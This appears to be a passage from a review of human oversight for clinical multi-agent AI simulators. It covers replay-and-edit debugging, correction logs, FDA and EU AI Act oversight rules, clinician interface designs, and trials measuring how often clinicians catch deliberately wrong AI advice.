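To correct an agent's message properly, a user needs to return to the moment before the message, change it, and let the other agents continue from there. Software developers already have tools for this. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, which saves every agent's state before each message. When a user edits an earlier message, the tool restores the saved state and starts a new branch, leaving the original run intact.

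Eight people with experience of language models each spent half an hour using AGDebugger to try to repair a failed web search by a team of five agents. They made 24 edits, most of which added more specific instructions. Only two of the eight got the agents to the right answer, and both had edited messages near the start. Several others could not tell whether their edits had made any difference.

Reading was also slow. In an earlier part of the study, participants spent about ten minutes on a log of 71 or 90 messages before trying an edit. At that pace, the 864 pieces of text from a 12-hour Organ-Agents run would take nearly two hours to read, although many are short.

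A corrected run may also succeed by luck. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs from three systems of agents that perform tasks on the web. They tried to repair each one in several ways:

| Method | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Up to three complete reruns, with no correction | 6.9% |
| One edit at a step with signs of a problem | 20.1% |
| One edit at a random step | 3.7% |
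| One edit at the last step | 1.3% |

The team also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once, even at temperature zero. A better result after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction helped. The targeted edits did much better than chance but still left four out of five failures unrepaired. The team did not separate the benefit of picking the right step from the benefit of giving better instructions.

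For these edits, the team's software replayed the recorded responses up to the chosen step and generated new ones from there. A simulator could use the same method to test a clinician's correction. It would restore the run at step 6, continue it 20 times with the correction and 20 times without, and compare the averages. Everything before step 6 would be identical, so any difference beyond random variation would come from the correction.

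A correction that works does not show which agent was at fault. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automatically edited agents' messages and plans, turning 18 to 28% of failed attempts into successes on two sets of tasks. They found that any of several edits could repair the same failure. When they reviewed 29 failed runs in which other researchers had identified a single faulty step, they considered the choice uncertain in 14. In Organ-Agents, a forecast might be too low because the Correlator selected an old cuff reading, and a clinician could fix it by changing either the selection or the forecast. If the clinician changed the forecast, developers might then retrain the organ agent although the Correlator was at fault.

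### A medical case with breakpoints

*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates a series of medical visits with agents that play a pediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and other specialists. The agents share one patient record. A researcher can pause the simulation after each visit and ask an agent what it believes without adding the question to the conversation. The researcher can also replay the case with new documents, different laboratory results or another order of visits.

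The team tested it on one invented case, a child who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Early notes in the record strongly influenced later agents, even when newer evidence contradicted them, and hiding those notes reduced the effect. Correcting a wrong summary in a simulator may therefore not be enough if other agents have already copied it. A user would need to find those copies or restart the run from a point before the first one.

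The agents' answers during a pause also depended on the question. After the second visit, the pediatrician agent was "skeptical" that an infection had triggered the symptoms. When the researchers instead asked for a list of likely diagnoses, the agent put an infection-triggered syndrome first. A clinician who questions an agent before correcting it could therefore be misled about what needs correcting.

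Ask WhAI stores each response and reuses it when the prompt, model version, temperature and order of messages are all the same. Unless the user turns this caching off, it hides random variation, as a fixed random seed does.

### Corrections by practicing clinicians

Clinicians have corrected the output of medical agents in several studies, but mostly after the agents had finished. In Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, a team of agents called g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and drafted a note with a diagnosis and plan. Experienced primary care physicians then edited the drafts without knowing whether a program or a clinician had written them.

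Independent physicians judged that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits to drafts written by other physicians improved the diagnosis in 12. Edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses less often partly because its leading diagnosis was already correct in 82% of scenarios, which left fewer errors to fix.

Two studies come closer to everyday care. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 reports that a program had drafted. They corrected a minor problem in one, but saved no time overall because they still had to check everything. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), physicians watched live as real patients chatted with AMIE, the system from which g-AMIE was developed. They had instructions to interrupt if they saw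 a risk of harm or severe distress, or if the patient asked to stop. Setting such criteria in advance would also make sense for a simulator.

None of these clinicians changed one agent's output and then followed the effect through a patient's simulated next few hours.

Clinicians often correct a program using information the program lacked. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical visits for which a program had drafted notes. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician made at least one change that the program's input did not support. Such a change can be correct, for example if the patient mentioned something in the corridor. But when the team trained models on simulated edits of this kind, the models produced more unsupported statements. Filtering out the unsupported edits largely prevented this.

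If developers retrained a simulator on clinicians' corrections, one wrong correction could affect later patients too. The same could happen in a simulator with an editable memory, which the imaging system in *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis* (2025) already uses to keep experts' feedback.

### What a correction log should record

A useful log would let another person repeat the original run, see exactly what the clinician changed, and judge whether the change helped. For the man with pneumonia, an entry might look like this:

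| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Chart at 14:00, with model versions, temperature and random seed |
| Messages | Every prompt and output in order, and which outputs went into which later prompts |
| Change | Summary at step 1: "urine output steady" became "urine output halved in two hours" |
| Person and time | Intensive-care physician, 14:06 |
| Reason and source | Hourly urine chart, which the simulator had already received |
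| Confidence | High |
| Average forecast for 20:00, from 20 runs each | 63 mmHg without the correction, 61 with it |
| Measurement at 20:00 | 60 mmHg |

The first two rows follow the replay software of Luan and colleagues, which stores the starting state, the settings, the order of events and every response. A stored seed alone would not guarantee the same outputs. Jeong and colleagues found that developers need to separate the program's mistakes from facts it never received, so the source of the correction matters.

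To undo a correction, the software has to restore the state from before it. Typing the old value back in does not work. Suppose the clinician wrongly adds 5 mmHg at step 6 and notices at step 8. If 90% of the error carries over at each step, about 4 mmHg is left, so subtracting 5 would make the forecast about 1 mmHg too low. Other organ agents may also have used the wrong pressure by then. If the clinician made more corrections after step 6, someone has to check whether each one still makes sense in the restored run.

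A log cannot undo a treatment that has already been given. Epperson and colleagues give the example of an agent that has already sent an email, and a dose of norepinephrine is much harder to take back. The log should therefore also record what the clinician did after seeing the forecast. This record is also needed to score the correction. If both sets of runs assumed more fluid but the man received norepinephrine instead, his blood pressure at 20:00 is not evidence of which forecast was better.

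## Interfaces for clinicians: legal requirements and design studies

Developers of clinical simulators have to decide what clinicians can see and change on the screen. In the United States, these choices can affect whether the program counts as a medical device. In the European Union, the AI Act will require many medical AI systems to support human oversight. Neither set of rules prescribes a particular screen design, so developers also need evidence from studies with clinicians.

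### Independent review in US law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and corrected slightly on 29 January. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four criteria:

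1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It gives a clinician recommendations to consider, without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment.
4. It is meant to let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

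Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device that the FDA can regulate. Independent review is therefore a condition for staying outside device regulation. Adding an explanation panel does not exempt a sepsis simulator that fails another criterion.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the required inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the software. The description should let clinicians judge whether the data represent their patient. The output should also identify missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. Developers may achieve the same purpose in other ways, and some may need to test whether clinicians can use the information.

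Organ-Agents, as published, would have trouble meeting these recommendations because it shows an old cuff reading without marking it as old, records drugs without units and reports forecast errors without a scale. Showing all 864 pieces of text from a 12-hour run would not solve the problem, since the guidance warns against information overload and recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first.

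Urgent decisions are a bigger obstacle to exemption. The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software gave no warning. Under this interpretation, even an excellent explanation would not exempt a simulator that clinicians use for urgent decisions.

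The 2022 guidance placed the limit on urgent decisions under the third criterion, and the revised guidance moved it to the fourth. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), this move did not change the FDA's overall approach, and the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

### Where a sepsis simulator would fall

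A simulator that helps a clinician choose between fluid and norepinephrine for the man with pneumonia would almost certainly be a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that warns of sepsis and software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to detect deterioration. Organ-Agents works with more frequent, half-hourly values.

The status of other uses is less clear:

| Use of the simulator | Likely US status | Reason |
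|---|---|---|
| Forecast from half-hourly vital signs, to choose a treatment now | Device | Repeated measurements and an urgent decision |
| Forecast from half-hourly vital signs, to plan tomorrow's care | Probably a device | Less urgent, but still based on repeated measurements |
| List of fluid options based on daily blood tests | Possibly not a device | Close to one of the FDA's non-device examples, if clinicians can review the basis |
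| Replay of old cases for teaching | Probably not a device | No decision about a current patient |

Blood tests every few hours are hard to classify. The FDA treats a daily blood panel for a hospital patient as medical information, but it treats repeated tests of troponin, a marker of heart damage, over 24 hours as a pattern. It acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements. A developer could give the simulator less frequent results to avoid having it classed as a device, but the simulator would then miss changes that matter in sepsis.

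The argument that a forecast is not a recommendation, since it leaves the choice of treatment to the clinician, looks weak. The FDA's examples of devices include a program that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital. The agency says this program gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision. It also distinguishes a general prediction of future cardiovascular risk from a prediction for the next 24 hours, which it regards as a device. A six-hour sepsis forecast is much closer to the 24-hour prediction.

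Naming a single treatment would make an exemption even harder to get. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For this man, both fluid and norepinephrine may be reasonable, so the policy may not cover software that recommends only one of them.

Different parts of one program can also have different legal status. A function that only summarizes the patient's record might not count as a device, even if the forecasting function does. This division could be hard to maintain in a system of agents, because the Analyzer's summary influences which variables the forecasting agent receives.

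### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, intervene while the system is operating, and stop it, according to the summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*.

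These duties match observing and correcting fairly well. A clinician who oversees a simulator would need to see unusual inputs and outputs and be able to stop a run. The article is less clear about how much control over individual agents it requires. Clinicians can override a forecast by ignoring it and treating the patient as they think best, without changing any agent's message. A developer could therefore argue that it is enough to provide a stop button and leave clinicians free to ignore the forecast. A regulator might reply that clinicians cannot step in effectively unless they can correct the summary or value that caused the error.

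Article 14 does not require a tool that lets clinicians edit the simulator's inputs to see how its forecast changes. If a developer includes one, the duty to support correct interpretation would require the developer to warn clinicians not to read the difference between two forecasts as the effect of the treatment.

Most medical AI would come under these rules because of how Europe regulates devices. *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, from Taylor Wessing, explains that an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. This covers most clinical decision-support software. A few low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk category, but a simulator that guides the treatment of septic patients is unlikely to be among them.

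The oversight rules do not yet apply to these devices. In July 2026 the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postpones the starting date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities.

Several things could still change what Article 14 means for a simulator:

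- **Overlap with device law.** By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection. It can then limit the corresponding duties in the AI Act, including those in Article 14, as long as overall protection does not fall.
- **Products already on sale.** A system that is on the market before the starting date comes under the high-risk rules only after a significant change to its design. It is unclear whether retraining a simulator on new patients would count. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
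- **Reform of device law.** In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

The reform is contested. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organizations, warned in September that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December. A developer who starts designing a simulator now therefore knows the date set by current law, but not which oversight duties will apply then.

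The AI Act exempts systems, including prototypes, that developers create and use solely for scientific research. The exemption would not cover a simulator sold to hospitals for patient care. For the stage between research and sale, the European Union has extended the rules on real-world testing to AI in medical devices, subject to safeguards and the existing rules on device studies.

### The g-AMIE cockpit

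The law does not specify what a good oversight screen looks like. Vedadi and colleagues based their system, g-AMIE, on how experienced physicians supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It interviews the patient but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or personal treatment advice. A physician later reviews the case, edits the drafts, and decides what to tell the patient.

The system has three kinds of agent, all of which use Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. A dialogue agent takes the patient's history, lists possible diagnoses, and asks more questions to narrow the list. A guardrail agent checks every reply and can remove individual medical advice. After the conversation, a third agent writes a note and a draft message to the patient.

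To design the review screen, the team held one-hour interviews with ten outpatient physicians who had 6 to 30 years of experience. The physicians described how they make decisions and sketched their ideal interface. They wanted to be able to edit the note and see the original conversation. They also preferred a familiar format, the SOAP note, which separates what the patient reports (subjective) from what others can measure (objective) and gives an assessment and a plan.

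The resulting "clinician cockpit" has the conversation on the left, the four-part note in the middle, and the message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit every section of the note and the drafted message, but not the conversation. At the end, the physician either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician can thus refuse a draft that lacks enough support without repairing it.

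A simulator could use a similar layout, with measurements on the left, the forecast in the middle and a draft summary on the right. It would also make sense to make the measurements read-only and have clinicians test changes, such as a different blood pressure, in a labeled copy. Otherwise, someone could mistake a hypothetical value for a real one.

The 60 scenarios with patient actors belonged to a randomized study in which three groups conducted the interviews by text:

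- g-AMIE;
- primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice;
- nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

g-AMIE and two human groups each had to withhold individual advice, write a note and draft a message. Primary care physicians with at least five years of experience then reviewed the drafts in the cockpit interface, and independent physicians rated the results. Vedadi and colleagues found that g-AMIE did better than both human groups at taking histories, summarizing cases, and proposing diagnoses and plans. The reviewing physicians also preferred working with its drafts.

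The human groups had to follow a procedure designed for an AI system, and the team acknowledges that the study probably underestimates clinicians. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of restricted interview and averaged more years of practice.

The study is also weaker evidence for the cockpit than for g-AMIE. Reviewers used the same cockpit for every draft, so the comparison shows only which group wrote better drafts. To find out whether the cockpit helps, the team would need to give the same drafts to physicians with and without it. Editing is a particular concern because physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better.

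In one real case from the study, g-AMIE's note did not mention that the patient's next steps might require hospital care. A reviewer could miss this error because checking each statement in the note against the conversation does not reveal omissions. A simulator's summary could similarly leave out falling urine output. A fixed list of items that every summary must cover would make such gaps easier to spot.

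### Review after the fact and decisions at the bedside

Vedadi and colleagues report that physicians spent less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than physicians in earlier research had spent on entire consultations. The comparison is between separate studies, so differences in the physicians or cases could explain part of the saving. Follow-up consultations also reduce it. For example, if a review took 6 minutes, a consultation took 12, and one review in three led to a follow-up, the average physician time per patient would be 10 minutes, and the saving would fall from 6 minutes to 2.

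The main advantage of the arrangement is that the physician need not be present during the interview. Someone with a minor complaint can often wait an hour for a reply, but the man with pneumonia may need treatment before anyone reviews his case. In intensive care, a forecast for 14:30 is useless to a physician who opens it at 14:40.

In intensive care, a physician could use a less urgent time, such as morning rounds, to review the simulator's description of the patient, correct mistakes, and agree with the nurses on which changes should trigger a new run. Later forecasts would then rely on background the physician had reviewed. However, the physician's approval would become outdated as new measurements arrived, so the screen would need to show when someone last checked each part.

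### What intensive-care clinicians did with sepsis advice

Sivaraman and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied the kind of decision a sepsis simulator would support. They built an interface that recommended treatments and explained its recommendations, then asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make decisions about real patient cases. The cases came from records, so the decisions did not affect anyone's care.

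Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. The researchers call this negotiation. For example, if the AI recommended both fluid and a vasopressor, a clinician might start the vasopressor and wait for another measurement before giving fluid.

A screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons would record this clinician's decision incorrectly. A simulator should let the user change fluid and vasopressor separately and test a delay. Each combination would need its own set of runs, because adding the separate effects of fluid and norepinephrine could miss an interaction between them.

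The increase in confidence is harder to interpret, because explanations could raise it by helping clinicians recognize good advice or by making bad advice more convincing. Sepsis treatment often has no agreed right answer, and patients can die after good decisions, so agreement with the AI is a poor measure of whether an explanation helped.

### SepsisLab and the next test

SepsisLab deals with an earlier stage, when clinicians are still working out whether a patient has sepsis. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*. They began by investigating why clinicians had stopped using a sepsis prediction tool in their hospital's record system. They concluded that such tools should help clinicians form hypotheses and gather data, instead of only predicting the final diagnosis.

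SepsisLab adds three functions to a sepsis prediction model. It projects how the patient's risk will develop, shows the uncertainty of the projection, and suggests laboratory tests that could reduce that uncertainty. This gives the clinician a way to act on an uncertain forecast, which a confidence score of 0.79 alone does not.

An invented example shows how a suggested test could work in a simulator. Suppose the man with pneumonia has no recent lactate result, and the simulator assigns equal probability to a high and a normal value. It forecasts an average pressure of 58 mmHg with high lactate and 68 mmHg with normal lactate. In both cases, individual runs have a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. Each average is 5 mmHg from the midpoint, so the overall standard deviation is √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 mmHg, before the lactate test and 4 mmHg after it. A cholesterol test that left the forecast unchanged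 would not reduce the uncertainty.

A test may narrow the forecast without helping the clinician decide. If the clinician would start norepinephrine at a blood pressure of either 58 or 68 mmHg, the lactate result does not change the choice. The calculation also relies on the relationship between lactate and blood pressure that the simulator has learned. If it has learned that relationship badly, it may recommend the wrong test and then narrow its forecast without justification.

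Six clinicians tried the SepsisLab prototype and commented on its design. Their responses were promising. This kind of evaluation can reveal confusing screens or missing functions, but six people's comments cannot establish whether the uncertainty display improves diagnoses or whether the suggested tests are worth the blood draws, money and time they require.

### Agents that explain vital signs

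In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series*, Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents writes better explanations for clinicians than a single model does. Their system, Vivaldi, interprets vital signs from emergency-department visits but does not simulate what happens next.

Vivaldi imitates a hospital team. A triage agent calculates safety measures and sets warning thresholds for each patient. A doctor agent forms hypotheses, a consultant agent criticizes them, and a coder agent writes and runs code to analyze the data and draw charts. After up to three rounds, another agent writes the final explanation.

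Emergency-medicine experts provided 109 anonymous evaluations of explanations from five language models, each working either alone or within the team of agents. They rated qualities such as factual accuracy, relevance, justification and trust. The results depended on the type of model:

- For models without extended reasoning and for models specialized in medicine, working in a team improved relevance and justification. One rose by 6.9 points and the other by 9.7, but the paper's abstract and its list of contributions disagree about which was which.
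- For models that already reason at length, the team arrangement often made the explanations worse, with relevance falling by up to 14 points.

Adding agents doesn't reliably improve an explanation, and a strong model may explain a patient's vital signs more clearly on its own. The experts' ratings do not measure faithfulness.

Calculations by ordinary software look more promising. Gabrielli and colleagues scored how well each arrangement assigned patients to levels of urgency, using F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false positives. When agents could run code, F1 rose from 40.7 to 65.4 for models without extended reasoning, but only from 61.0 to 64.6 for reasoning models. The researchers attribute the smaller rise to the team of agents in one passage and to the code in another, so the comparison apparently does not separate their effects.

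Calculating simple facts with code still makes sense. The Analyzer in Organ-Agents gave an unchanged breathing rate two contradictory labels. A short program would not have done this, and a clinician could check the program's rule. Vivaldi saves the code behind each analysis, which gives a reviewer something more definite to inspect than a written rationale.

Code can hide information too. Before analysis, Vivaldi's software discards systolic pressures below 50 mmHg and oxygen saturations below 70% as implausible. Many such readings are errors, but a patient in severe shock can have a real systolic pressure of 48 mmHg. A display for intensive care should show such readings with a warning and let the clinician decide whether they are real.

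The doctor agent also scores charts for relevance and keeps the top three. This prevents clutter, but an agent with the wrong hypothesis may discard the chart that contradicts it. A reviewer would need an easy way to open the discarded charts, or at least a chart of the main vital signs that no agent can remove.

Regulatory constraints kept the team from deploying Vivaldi with patients. The experts reviewed recorded cases instead, so their ratings do not show whether clinicians would have time to read the explanations during a busy shift.

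### Which features have evidence behind them

These studies support some interface features more than others:

| Feature | Evidence from clinicians | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Source data beside the output | Physicians asked for it when helping to design g-AMIE's cockpit | Whether they catch more errors with it than without it |
| Editable drafts | Physicians asked for them and used them in 60 scenarios | Whether edits improve forecasts |
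| Uncertainty display | Six clinicians reviewed one in SepsisLab | Whether it changes decisions for the better |
| Suggested next tests | The same six clinicians reviewed them | Whether the tests help patients |
| Separate control of each treatment | Clinicians often followed only part of the sepsis advice | Whether separate controls improve decisions |
| Explanations written by several agents | Experts preferred them for some models and not for others | Whether they help clinicians find errors |
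| Labels for old or missing data | The FDA recommends identifying missing or unexpected inputs, but none of these studies tested labels alone | Whether clinicians notice and use them |
| Comparison of treatments through input edits | None with Organ-Agents | Whether clinicians understand what the difference means |

The evidence that clinicians want a feature is strongest for source data and editable drafts. Source data is the safer of the two, because displaying measurements does not change the forecast, whereas an edit can introduce a new error. Little direct evidence supports labels for old data, but they are easy to add and would fix a specific fault in the published Organ-Agents case, so developers need not wait for a trial.

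Many users will read an uncertainty band around a forecast as the range in which the patient's pressure will probably fall, but a band calculated only from repeated runs of the simulator leaves out errors in what the simulator has learned. Unless the developer has checked the band against real measurements, a clear display may give users more false confidence than a confusing one.

To find out which features work, researchers would need to change one at a time. They could give all clinicians the same forecasts, show the source data to only half of the clinicians, and measure their decisions as well as their opinions of the screen. Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice use similar designs. For intensive care, researchers should also repeat the task with a realistic time limit and interruptions, because a clinician who benefits from a chart during a quiet review may never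 open it while a patient's blood pressure is falling.

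## Whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice

A clinician who oversees a simulator has to reject its bad forecasts and keep the good ones. No published study has tested whether clinicians can do this with a simulator made of language-model agents. But researchers have given clinicians other kinds of AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and recorded their responses. In some groups hardly anyone resisted the errors, while one group stopped more than four fifths of them.

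### Chatbot advice on written cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half got the recommendations as the model wrote them, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

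Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

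Every physician had the training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. The comparison group had good advice, so some of the gap between the groups may come from help the other group missed rather than harm from the errors.

A follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a warning display. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Physicians with this display scored 7.6 points higher than those without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

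The traffic light is a second opinion, which makes it well suited to catching planted errors. The researchers had altered the advice, so models that had no part in the alteration would tend to disagree with it. But if three models share a mistake, the light will be green. Three simulators trained on the same Boston records would probably share the confounding in those records, so their agreement about the effect of fluid would be weak evidence that they were right.

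Physicians can also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a trial with 50 physicians, some of whom could use a language model alongside their usual reference sources. Those physicians scored about 2 points higher than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Some physicians may have rejected correct diagnoses, but others may have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answer.

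### A biased model and its heatmaps

To test whether bad advice is worse than none, researchers need a comparison with cases that clinicians judge without AI. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included such cases. Its 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. For each patient with respiratory failure, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

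The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marks the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the prediction. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%:

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
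| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model's harm was several times as large as the standard model's benefit. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate this harm, which is a slightly stronger claim than their data support. The heatmaps' estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have slightly increased the harm or removed more than half of it.

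A heatmap might not help clinicians catch wrong AI advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with explanations that pointed to signs such as low bone density. To catch the bias, a clinician had to notice that the marked area was bone, recall that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and work out that the model was relying on age.

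Radiologists lost far more in a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
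|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first column includes any help from correct suggestions, so the drop overstates the harm of wrong suggestions compared with no AI. Even so, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

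The experiments closest to a sepsis simulator come from a team at Imperial College London. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 86 intensive-care doctors each use a computer to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the measurements that had most influenced the AI.

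The AI's advice changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour without the explanatory list of measurements and 85 mL an hour with it, so the explanation did not increase the advice's influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness also did not predict whether they followed the advice, which suggests that clinicians' opinions of an interface may be a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. Some doctors said the listed measurements made no physiological sense.

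*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians catch dangerous AI advice. The researchers built a mock intensive care unit with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation, and chose again. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and two were extreme over- or underdoses.

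The physicians also decided whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe ones (95% interval 75 to 91) and 29% of the safe ones (21 to 37). The abstract compares 92% with 29%, but only the 92% includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion.

Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The errors were extreme, and the physicians had already committed to a dose of their own and were under no time pressure. The researchers had told them that nobody had yet evaluated the AI on new patients, and then asked them directly whether they would stop it. Clinicians using a simulator would not normally be asked that question. The share of subtler errors caught in a busy unit could be much lower.

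Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, and physicians who had the same information about a patient chose very different doses even before they saw any advice. Some of those who stopped a safe recommendation probably just preferred another reasonable treatment, so the 29% is not simply a rate of mistakes.

The 83% figure also understates how much unsafe advice affected doses. After seeing unsafe advice, physicians changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The most affected physicians tended to ask for a second opinion, which may have limited the danger. Still, clinicians who would refuse to carry out a recommendation may shift their own decision partway toward it. A forecast that they only half believe could have the same effect.

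In one of the two unsafe cases, the "nurse" then tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had intended to stop the unsafe recommendation changed their minds and let it through.

All the physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, and Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analyzed the 19 with usable recordings in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The AI screen showed four explanations beside each recommendation, including the measurements that mattered most and the predicted change in mortality. The physicians looked at the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the additional looks went to the recommendation itself. Individual explanations got an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to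 confirm or rule out a difference.

The explanations could hardly have helped physicians spot unsafe advice, because the researchers used the same ones for the safe and unsafe versions of each case. The physicians seem to have caught the errors by comparing the dose with their own judgment. Festor and colleagues also found that physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice.

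### Explanations that make an error visible

Explanations have worked better when they gave people something to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) used maze tasks that required no medical knowledge. In one experiment with 31 people, the AI sometimes proposed a route that went through a wall. One version of the explanation stopped after the mistake, and the other highlighted where the route crossed the wall. People with the highlighted version accepted fewer wrong answers. Vasconcelos et al. conclude that people do not overrely on an AI when they know it is wrong.

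A simulator could similarly flag errors that software can detect, such as a blood pressure reading that is six hours old or a liver enzyme level below zero. But no software can flag a wrong forecast whose inputs and values all look normal.

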